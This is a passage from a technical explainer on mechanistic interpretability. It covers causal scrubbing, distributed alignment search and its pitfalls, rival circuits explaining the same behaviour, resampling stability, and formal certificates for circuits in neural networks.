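For the earlier input 1, 2, 3, with S at L₁ and c at L₂, the tester may fill L₁ from a run on 0, 3, 8 and L₂ from a run on 7, 7, 3. A network that works as described still answers 6. A network that instead holds b + c at L₁ and a at L₂ gets 11 and 7, so it answers 18. The lookup table for one-digit sums also fails under the explanation that its 45 neurons for sums of ten or more represent a carry. The activations of those neurons should then be interchangeable between 7 + 5 and 8 + 9, but after the swap the table gives 17 for 7 + 5.

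For a language model, the usual measure is loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token. The result is reported as the percentage of loss recovered, which is scaled like the score f in *MIB*. The intact model's loss is 100%, and the loss when the outputs come from unrelated inputs is 0%. Redwood Research applied the test to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a network that checks whether parentheses balance, and used it to refine the explanations of both.

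The test can reject an explanation that omits something the model uses, because it fills the omitted part with activations from unrelated inputs. For example, someone who claimed that Geiger and colleagues' hand-built adder adds a + b to c would have to treat the middle unit as irrelevant. The test would reject that claim, because filling the unit from another input changes the answer. The test can also reject an explanation that names the right part but the wrong variable, as with the two orders of addition.

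The test is much worse at catching an explanation that is too weak. If the explanation is that everything in the network matters, no activations can be replaced, so it recovers 100% of the loss even though nothing has been explained. Similarly, if someone claims only that L₁ depends on a and b, its activations can be replaced only with those from inputs that have the same a and b. This claim passes on the adder even though it omits that L₁ holds their sum. A percentage of loss recovered therefore means little unless we know which replacements the explanation allowed.

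Scrubbing also cannot distinguish between two explanations that group the inputs in the same way. The same inputs share a value whether L₁ holds a + b or the square of a + b, so the tester makes the same replacements. As with ablation scores, averaging can also hide errors. For example, if an explanation omits one part that helps the model and another that hurts it, the two effects can cancel out.

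### Learning where a variable is

So far, the places tested for a variable have been whole units or sets of activations chosen beforehand. In real models, a variable may be spread over many neurons that also carry other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) addresses this with distributed alignment search (DAS). The method rotates the activation vector into new coordinates, replaces one or a few of them with their values from another run, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation, while the network's weights stay fixed, until runs with copied values give the answers the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theory, which covers variables distributed in this way.

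DAS is now common, and some papers accept its score without questioning what produced it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for example, takes a high IIA to mean that the model faithfully implements the hypothesis. But the search optimises agreement under intervention, which is also what IIA measures, so a high score may come from the flexibility of the search rather than the network's own computation.

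### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, take this worry to its limit. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction says that the map from activations to variables must be a rotation, or even linear. They prove that if any invertible map is allowed, then under fairly weak conditions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The argument rests on these premises:

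- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

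A network that adds b and c first shows why these are enough, provided all three numbers can still be recovered from the layer under study. Some function of the activations then gives a + b, although the network never uses it. The map can put a + b into one coordinate and everything else into the others. If we copy the value 9 from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 2, 3, the first coordinate becomes 9, while the rest still identify the input as 1, 2, 3, whose a + b is 3. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the map's designer is free to choose which activations the map turns it back into. The designer can choose activations that make the network answer 9 + 3 = 12, and can do the same for every other pair of inputs, so IIA reaches 100% because the map has done the addition.

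The premise that no information is lost matters because, if the layer held only a and b + c, the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 would give the same activations, and no map could recover a + b from them. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely keep all the information, ignoring rounding. They also cite others' work reconstructing texts from their embeddings. The premise about outputs is less certain to hold, since some architectures cannot in theory produce every output, but such failures seem to be rare in practice.

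Even when a suitable map has been proved to exist, it may be impossible to find from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, from linear ones to invertible neural networks with several layers. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors match, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With the most complex map, a randomly initialised network reached an IIA of over 80% on this task, which has only two possible answers.

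Their other test used indirect object sentences and the Pythia models, an open family with checkpoints saved throughout training. The algorithm chooses which name to output using one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. An eight-layer map gave an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. It also matched the algorithm, though less well, to fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that never learn the task. On the largest model they tried, with 410 million parameters, the same map scored close to 100% both before and after the model started to learn the task, around step 3,000 of training.

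These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are also more damaging, because an untrained model has no algorithm for this task that the map could have found. However, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map for an algorithm that begins by copying the first vector into a variable. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map having too little capacity.

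### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect agreement only in the fully trained model, and their IIA during training roughly followed the model's accuracy, as a test of the model should. Sutter and colleagues find this pattern suggestive but say they cannot turn it into a formal justification. The IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so linear maps too may learn part of the task.

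There is also evidence that models encode some things non-linearly, such as numbers on a helix, and a linear map can miss such a variable. The dilemma in the paper's title is the choice between maps that may be too weak to find a variable and maps strong enough to find any variable, whether or not it is there.

Another reply is to test on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, and IIA was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a variable for their order. The 100% scores also came from unseen test data, but the names in that data had appeared in training. A held-out test therefore provides little evidence unless the new inputs differ from the training inputs in something the claimed algorithm does not depend on.

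A third option is to limit or penalise the complexity of the map. Researchers using probes faced the same question earlier, because a powerful probe can memorise an answer that the network doesn't represent. They proposed measuring how well a probe learns random labels, or plotting its accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on a standard. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts brought the random-label control to causal abstraction in 2024. Another control that takes little compute is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, and the Pythia results suggest that a complex map would often fail it.

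None of this affects a test whose map is fixed before the intervention. For example, the designer of a written component can say in advance which activations hold a carry.

### When a linear direction misleads

Restricting the map to a single direction does not remove the problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that changing an activation along one direction can have the predicted effect even if the model never uses that direction as a variable. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let p_A and p_B be the components along v of the activations on inputs A and B. Copying from A into B changes the activation on B to

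act_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Consider a layer with two coordinates. The first differs between inputs A and B, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 on both inputs, but changing it would change the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction disconnected and the second dormant. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) on A and (−1, 0) on B, and v points halfway between the two axes, so v = (1, 1)/√2. Then p_A − p_B is √2, and the patch adds (1, 1) to the activation on B, giving (0, 1). The patch has used the difference in the disconnected coordinate to move the dormant one from 0 to 1, so the output changes as if the model had received A.

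Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small. On the indirect object task, DAS found a direction inside an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Makelov and colleagues argue that any MLP layer between two components that exchange a feature is likely to contain such a direction. MLP layers are vulnerable because they have many more neurons than outputs, so many directions in them have no effect on later layers. In the same paper, DAS also found a single direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments on the mechanism supported that direction's role. Intervening on either direction changed the output, so that effect alone could not distinguish the two cases.

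In a 2024 reply, summarised in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu and colleagues object that a direction can be real even if later layers ignore part of it. Suppose that the activations in the example had been (1, 1) on A and (−1, −1) on B. The model would then encode the difference along the same v, and later layers would read only its second coordinate. This is a fair objection to rejecting every direction with an unread part, but removing that part and patching along the second coordinate alone distinguishes the two cases. The output still changes in the genuine case but not in the misleading one, where the second coordinate is 0 on both inputs.

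*Parasite Features* describes a failure that this check would not catch. Suppose one direction separates the inputs by some property and another changes the output, and both are active in ordinary use but unrelated. A linear map can combine them so that copying the property from one run to another changes the output. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever the inputs are separated well enough, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. As a deliberately absurd test, they looked in a Pythia model for a variable that makes a verb plural when the subject of the sentence is a woman, and they found one with their map.

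They found a more troubling case in two-digit addition. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these sums right, and a carry from the units is an obvious variable to look for. The units carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11, so copying the absence of a carry from the second sum into the first should give 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable. A rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates succeeded much more often, which could have been mistaken for finding the model's carry variable.

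When Sutter and colleagues moved the activations around in those two coordinates, they found that one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and that another, roughly at right angles to it, raised or lowered the answer by 10. They could also use the same carry signal to shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which no carrying algorithm calls for. Removing both coordinates from the model only lowered its arithmetic accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average. Other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, but the result is evidence against the model storing the carry in these coordinates. They also ran the same search for a variable that the model plausibly does use, whether the subject is singular or plural when choosing between "is" and "are". In that case, the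 direction that separated the inputs also changed the output.

An ablation tests whether the model needs the supposed variable in ordinary use, which the intervention alone cannot show. Even perfect agreement under intervention also need not tie the variable to one place, because an exact abstraction remains exact under any invertible change in how one describes the network's activations (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, 2026).

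Searches of this kind sometimes fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for carries in four-digit addition, using a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to copy. The test pairs were strict, since only the digit that depended on the carry was supposed to change. On held-out problems, the intervention produced exactly the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. The rates were about as low on the problems used to choose the intervention, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so the search had found no usable carry even there, rather than finding one that failed to generalise. The model may not compute a carry, or it may hold the carry in a form or at a place that this search could not reach.

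## When several circuits explain the same behaviour

Each test described so far evaluates a single explanation, but in networks small enough to check completely, more than one explanation usually passes. Researchers who write about "the" indirect object circuit after one explanation passes are assuming that no competing explanation would have passed too.

### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or (XOR) takes two inputs, a and b, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One program for it is (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b). Another is (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a). Each program computes two intermediate values and then combines them:

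| a, b | First program: a OR b | First program: a AND b | Second program: a AND NOT b | Second program: b AND NOT a | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are only four inputs, so an observer can test them all. She then knows that the network computes XOR, but not which program it uses.

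An interchange intervention can distinguish the programs. Suppose she copies the first intermediate value from a run on 0, 1 into a run on 1, 0. In the first program, a OR b is 1 in both runs, so the answer stays at 1. In the second, a AND NOT b changes from 1 to 0, so the answer does too. The choice of intervention matters, because copying the second intermediate value between the same two runs leaves the answer at 1 in both programs.

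The observer also has to know where the intermediate values are and which activations count as 0 or 1. For example, a neuron that computes a + b has the value 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if the dividing line is between 0 and 1, and AND if the line is between 1 and 2.

### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and searched it exhaustively for explanations of its behaviour. They define an explanation as a circuit together with a mapping from its activations to the variables of an algorithm. They count two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if their algorithms differ, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

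Their first strategy was to find the circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself, with all other neurons and connections removed, and kept those that made no errors on the validation data. There were 85. They then went through each circuit layer by layer and listed every logic gate that was consistent with each neuron's activations. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. (The paper's overview diagram gives 25 "unique abstractions" for the same network, far fewer than the count in the text.)

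The second strategy was to start from an algorithm and look for places in the network that match it. Méloux and colleagues say that 56 formulas for XOR are simple enough for a network of depth three, but in this example they tried only the two programs above. Both reached an IIA of 100%, with 159 different mappings in total. Both can reach 100% despite the intervention on 1, 0 and 0, 1, because it distinguishes the programs only if their first variables are mapped to the same neurons.

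The totals count the same formula twice if it appears in two places, so they overstate the disagreement for anyone who cares about the algorithm and not about which neurons carry it out. The first strategy's test is also fairly weak because it checks only the outputs of an isolated circuit. But the second strategy used interventions and still accepted two different algorithms, even without the unrestricted maps that can match any network to any algorithm. The first strategy also missed some explanations because it never assigned one gate to several neurons.

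Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other logic gates and with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. These medians exclude networks where the search found no explanations. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

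Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models use the same neurons for many tasks, which is some reason to hope that they allow fewer explanations than their size suggests. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. But the part they searched was about as small as the XOR network, so the result shows that a larger network can have the same problem, not how much worse the problem gets with size.

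### Stricter tests on the rivals

More demanding tests eliminate some candidates, but the ranking of those that remain can depend on the test. In an XOR network with two neurons in each of its two hidden layers, several subsets of the neurons gave the right answer on all four inputs when run alone. Researchers compared the two leading subsets on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range, such as 0 and 10. Neither subset was clearly closer to the full network. When they trained the network without noise, one subset did better on noisy inputs and another on distant ones.

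Interventions helped somewhat. The researchers changed neurons that a subset shares with the full network and checked whether both outputs changed in the same way. With values from the neurons' normal range, one subset matched the network slightly better. With extreme values, most subsets passed, probably because the neurons' activation function is nearly flat there. The researchers also changed neurons outside each subset, which should have no effect if the subset explains the behaviour. Normal values had little effect, but extreme values changed the network's answers for every subset.

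The clearest result came from treating the whole subset as one part and the rest of the network as the other, and exchanging activations between runs on different inputs. Several subsets could carry the answer by themselves, but one did best when the test also checked whether the rest of the network could carry the answer without the subset. The same neurons can still be linked by different sets of connections, and all the leading variants tied. The interventions therefore singled out a set of neurons, using only four inputs, but did not determine the connections needed to specify a full circuit.

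### Rivals in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but narrower questions sometimes have a single answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in indirect object sentences. They ran interchange interventions on whole sets of heads and counted how often the output changed to match. They studied GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. All six are 98.9% to 99.8% accurate on the task. GPT-2 small needed three heads. In each of the other five, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was enough.

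That pair is unique only when the size of the set and the success rate it must reach are fixed. Adding a harmless third head would produce another set that works. At a threshold of 95%, some of the five models needed two heads and others needed three, so they didn't all have the same circuit despite their equal accuracy.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found more competing circuits at the level of single neurons. The study uses two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from him to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among the questions where the full group had this effect, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce it alone in 3 of 10 for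 Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama 3.2 1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma 3 1B.

Such pairs were more common when the model narrowly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when its preference was stronger (4 of 13). However, Yavuz chose the cutoff between these groups after seeing some of the results. Each pair gives different ways of changing an answer, which are not quite the same as different explanations of how the model reaches it. Copying activations from an unrelated question also considerably weakened the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect is general disruption.

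Different circuits can also reflect a single mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found circuits with different edges when it varied how common the words were in a copying task. However, edges found only with rare words, for example, also helped with common ones, and a core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between conditions did no harm. The paper attributes the differences to redundant routes in the model and to a search that removes edges one at a time, keeping whichever route the data happens to favour.

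*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite for its own circuits, which were not functionally interchangeable. Two different edge lists may therefore describe one mechanism or two. Comparing the lists cannot settle which, but exchanging activations can provide some evidence.

### Repeating the search

Running the same search again on slightly different data may produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much this happens with EAP-IG, a method introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between a prompt and a corrupted one, rather than using the gradient on one prompt as plain EAP does, so the estimate depends less on a single point.

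The study covers GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, on indirect objects, the greater-than task and subject-verb agreement. For each combination, the researchers drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling prompts with replacement, and ran the whole search on each. They compared every pair of resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

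J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

Scores range from 0 for circuits with no edges in common to 1 for identical circuits. The average was 0.561, and two circuits of equal size with this score share about 72% of their edges. The average was 0.790 across newly generated datasets for the same task and 0.799 across paraphrased prompts. Overlap varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2, where the scores sometimes formed separate clusters, as if the search were switching between a few distinct circuits.

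Part of this variation comes from the model itself. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, Méloux and colleagues also measured each edge's effect exactly, without the gradient approximation that EAP uses. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. When EAP estimated the effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise.

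Changing the settings had a larger effect than changing the data. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one pair of settings gave greater-than circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only 3, an overlap of 0.086. Circuits of these sizes can overlap by at most 0.36, which happens when the larger contains the smaller. Yet their error rates were nearly equal, with the circuits disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs. On indirect objects, two settings gave an overlap of 0.071, or one shared edge out of 14.

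Many of these circuits are too unfaithful to the full model to count as rival explanations. The resampled circuits disagreed with the model on 44% of inputs on average, and the indirect object circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama disagreed on at least 69%. The two greater-than circuits are a better example of rivals because they were about equally accurate, but neither matches the model closely.

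High overlap can also be uninformative. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent from one prompt to the next, but largely because they contain the same MLP blocks whatever the task. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to their task but vary between prompts. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the Jaccard index counts weak and strong edges equally, so it can miss a stable core. They recommend reporting the average overlap and the variation in error under resampling. Both are measurements on particular samples, not proofs that a circuit survives a stated number of edits to the dataset.

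### What "certified" can mean

Some researchers would accept having several explanations, because an explanation that correctly predicts what a network does, including under interventions, is useful even if another does too. In their paper on XOR, Méloux and colleagues connect this position with the defence of distributed alignment search by Wu and colleagues, who argued that its explanations still allow prediction and control. On this view, both XOR programs could be certified for the same network, and the certificate would establish only that their predictions hold for a stated set of inputs and interventions. That is enough for someone who wants to change an answer in a tested way, but not for someone who wants to disable a behaviour by removing a circuit, since a second circuit may also be able to produce it.

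Others want several kinds of evidence to agree before they trust an explanation. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework by Vilas and colleagues, modelled on cognitive neuroscience, which calls for explanations at several levels and for attempts to refute them. "Certified" would then mean that an explanation had passed a list of tests, and the label's value would depend on how different the tests are. In the two-neuron XOR network, the tests on outputs added almost nothing to one another, but exchanging whole subsets provided further evidence. Even when an explanation passes every test, a rival explanation may pass them all too.

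If understanding requires a single explanation, a certificate has to exclude the alternatives. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives the example of sorting algorithms, which produce the same sorted list by different steps. Someone who describes the wrong algorithm has not understood the program, however well the description predicts its output. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the explanation with the fewest parts did not leave a single candidate. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest instead that an explanation should have to account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for each part it leaves out.

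He and colleagues work out when an experiment can exclude alternative mechanisms. They consider the mechanisms that would make the claim false and take the one closest to the real mechanism. They then measure D, the KL divergence per trial between the results the two would produce under the best choice of interventions. If D is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. If D is positive, a certificate with error probability α needs at least log(1/α)/D trials on average.

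For the two XOR programs, D is zero as long as the experimenter sees only outputs. Suppose she makes the intervention on 1, 0 and 0, 1 in a noisy network, which gives each program's predicted answer 90% of the time. D is then about 1.76 nats, and for an error probability of 5% she needs at least 3.0/1.76, or about 1.7, trials on average. The bound is this low because the second program is the only alternative. With a longer list of possible mechanisms, the closest alternative may be much harder to rule out, and the certificate doesn't cover mechanisms that were never on the list.

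The wording of the claim also matters. He et al. certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. A typical claim is that some set of at most k heads carries the answer, which is true whether there is one such set or many.

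## What a formal certificate for a circuit proves

Suppose a model computes relu(x₁) + 0.2·relu(x₂), and someone proposes relu(x₁) as its circuit. The circuit's error is 0.2·relu(x₂). If x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, the error is at most 0.2, which it reaches at x₂ = 1. We can therefore prove that the circuit stays within 0.2 of the model, but not within 0.1, because the error exceeds 0.1 whenever x₂ is above 0.5. Testing on samples can miss these larger errors. If x₂ is negative in every sample, the circuit and the model agree exactly on all of them. Even if x₂ is sampled uniformly from the range, there is a 6% chance that ten samples all show an error of 0.1 or less.

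A certificate proves a claim about every case in a specified set, rather than giving a score on samples. The size of that set matters as much as the tolerance. If x₂ could be as large as 5, the smallest provable tolerance for the same circuit would be 1.

### Proofs over a range of inputs

Hadad and colleagues certify circuits in small image classifiers with a neural network verifier. This program takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition the outputs must never meet, and tries to prove that no input in the range leads to such an output. In the invented example, it would calculate that relu(x₂) lies between 0 and 1, so the missing term lies between 0 and 0.2. In deeper networks, ranges worked out layer by layer soon become too wide to prove anything, so the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each separately.

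A verifier normally examines one network, whereas a claim about a circuit compares two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the model and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input. In the copy, every component outside the circuit has a fixed value α, which is zero in these experiments. The verifier then has to prove that

‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

Here f_C is the circuit, f_G the model and δ the tolerance. Z contains three test images of the same class and every image that differs from one of them by at most ε at each pixel.

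The search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search while checking only the three images themselves, then used the verifier to check whether the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance over all of Z.

| Network's task | Components | Size of circuit found from samples | Share of these that hold over Z | Size of certified circuit | Time per certified circuit |
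|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits all hold over Z because the search accepts only circuits that do. They have only a few more components than the others, but the search takes minutes instead of a fraction of a second. The networks are also very small. The one for digits has 10,479 trained weights, and GPT-2 small has about 12,000 times as many.

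A circuit could satisfy the certificate for digits and still choose a different digit from the model. The verifier compares the two only on their scores for the correct digit, with ε set to 0.01 and δ to 2.0. A difference of 2.0 in that score can change the odds of the correct digit against another by a factor of about seven, and the certificate doesn't limit the circuit's scores for the other digits.

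A wider range of inputs makes the certificate stronger but the circuit less useful. With ε at 0.05, none of the digit circuits found from samples held across the range, and the certified ones contained 28.8 of the 31 neurons on average. Raising ε from 0.005 to 0.01 for the aircraft network left certified circuits with 7.9 of its 8 filters. A circuit that contains the whole network always passes, so a certificate is informative only if the circuit is small. Some components may also remain only because the verifier timed out at 45 seconds per query.

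### Proofs over replacement values

These certificates still depend on setting the rest of the network to zero, and the choice of replacement value can change an ablation score considerably. Hadad and colleagues therefore define another certificate that covers every set of values the outside components could take when the model runs on inputs from a given range. The joined network now takes a fixed test image for the circuit and a separate input that supplies the outside values. The verifier has to prove that no second input in the range moves the circuit's output more than δ from the model's output on the test image.

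Depending on the dataset, 38% to 58% of circuits found with zero ablation passed this check, as did 33% to 63% of those found with mean ablation. Searching with the verifier took 3 to 90 minutes per circuit. The certified circuits were about the same size as the others, and smaller for digits, averaging 17 neurons compared with 20 for zero ablation. This certificate covers only the listed test images, but the method can also cover their neighbourhoods if the verifier checks both conditions together.

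### Proving that a circuit is small

A circuit that survives removal tests on single components may still contain a group that could go, as with the two constant nodes that Niels and Iván imagined. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four degrees of minimality and illustrate them with a network of six nodes whose values it combines by exclusive-or. The inputs are two bits, x₁ and x₂. Node v₁ equals x₂, v₂ and v₃ both equal x₁, v₄ and v₅ both equal x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The pairs cancel, so the network outputs x₂. Each of these circuits gives the right output on every input:

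- All six nodes together are quasi-minimal, which requires only that at least one node, such as v₁, be indispensable.
- {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal, because removing any single node breaks it, although v₂ and v₃ can go together.
- {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal, because no smaller part of it works.
- {v₁} is cardinally minimal, because no faithful circuit has fewer nodes.

The network contains two exact circuits with no nodes in common. {v₁} reads x₂ directly, while {v₂, v₄} recovers x₂ from x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂. So even here, a proof does not show how the network gets its answer.

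Stronger forms of minimality take far longer to establish. Hadad and colleagues take the definition of a quasi-minimal circuit, and a binary search that finds one in a logarithmic number of checks, from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham's 2025 study of the computational complexity of circuit discovery. For the network with 72 filters, the binary search needs about 7 checks. A single pass over the filters takes 72, and repeating passes until no more filters can be removed may take up to 2,628. The single pass took 50 minutes, or about 41 seconds per check, so 2,628 checks would take around 30 hours. Testing every subset of the filters at that rate would take about six quadrillion years.

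One pass is enough for subset-minimality if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove this property for circuits that must meet the conditions on inputs and on replacement values together, under two assumptions. First, the range of inputs used to generate the replacement values must include the range on which the circuit has to be faithful. Second, any mixture of activations from different inputs must be one that the model could also produce on a single input. Layered networks do not strictly satisfy the second assumption, because the activations in one layer determine those in the next.

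Each check is also hard, because verifying a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard. No known method is fast on every such network, though particular networks can be much easier to verify. Hadad and colleagues say that explanations with formal guarantees are often intractable to compute, and cite several papers in support, including the one by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham.

### Votes over thinned datasets

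A verifier takes the circuit as given. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, instead ask whether the search would have found the same circuit from a slightly different dataset, which is a real concern given how much circuits vary when researchers resample their prompts. The method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p, and run the search on what is left.
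2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component ends up in the circuit.
3. Include a component if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold τ, and exclude it if the share of votes against it is.
4. Abstain on the remaining components, which also leaves them out of the circuit.

The guarantee comes from comparing two datasets that differ by r edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes every example that differs, and the search then receives identical data in both cases. A component's share of the votes can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. A component with a share above τ keeps its majority for up to

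r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. For indirect object sentences in GPT-2 small, p is 0.95 and τ is 0.90. Nine edits can then lower a share by at most 37 percentage points, which leaves at least 53%. Ten edits could lower it by 40.1 points, to just under half, so r is 9. Because the shares are estimates from 1,000 votes, the guarantee is statistical, with 99.9% confidence.

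Anani and colleagues claim in their theorem that the decision on a certified component would be the same for every dataset within r edits, but they prove only that the majority stays on the same side. A component with 91% of the votes could fall to 54% after nine edits, which is still a majority but well below the 90% threshold. Someone who repeated the whole procedure on the edited dataset would abstain on that component and leave it out.

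In GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for identifying indirect objects kept 12.9% of the 32,491 candidate edges and answered every test sentence correctly. The ordinary search, EAP-IG, needed 30% to do the same. For a version of the greater-than task, the figures were 1% and 4%. The extra running time can be small, because the method scores each example once and reuses the scores in every vote. On ResNet-101, an image classifier with 3,840 candidate channels, certifying the circuit for one class took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single ordinary search.

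For images, the guarantee usually covers a single edit, because each class has only 50 images and heavier deletion leaves too few for the search. For the greater-than task, it covers 50 edits to a dataset of 100 prompts, with a deletion probability p of 0.99. At that rate, thinned datasets contain one prompt on average, and 37% are empty. A component could therefore get 90% of the votes only if the search also selected it when given no prompts, or if the sampling avoided empty datasets. The theorem also allows any replacement, including prompts for an unrelated task. A component may survive 50 such edits because the search selects it for almost any data, in which case its stability is weak evidence about the task.

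A stable circuit may also be unfaithful to the model. On ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits in ResNet-101 were 95% accurate, compared with 83% for the uncertified circuits and 78% for the full model. On a set of especially difficult photographs, they were 94% accurate, compared with 7% for the full model. Anani and colleagues take this as evidence that certification removes misleading features. But they test each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. The certified circuits also describe the model's behavior on the difficult photographs very poorly, because they are usually right where the model is wrong.

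### Shorter proofs from better explanations

None of these certificates uses an account of how the circuit works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use such an account to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model's head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to.

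Each proof consists of a program that computes a number b from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, b cannot exceed the model's true accuracy. A mistaken explanation can therefore make b low, but it cannot make the theorem false. Because the argument is short, the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The longest proof uses no explanation of the model and simply runs it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A shorter proof treats the attention pattern and the copying separately. It examines only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and assumes the least favourable order. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and proves an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Proofs that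 use the whole explanation take about 2²¹ operations, and the best of them proves at least 70.2%. Some others of about the same length prove very little, and one gives a bound equivalent to only 57 correct answers across the 16.8 million inputs.

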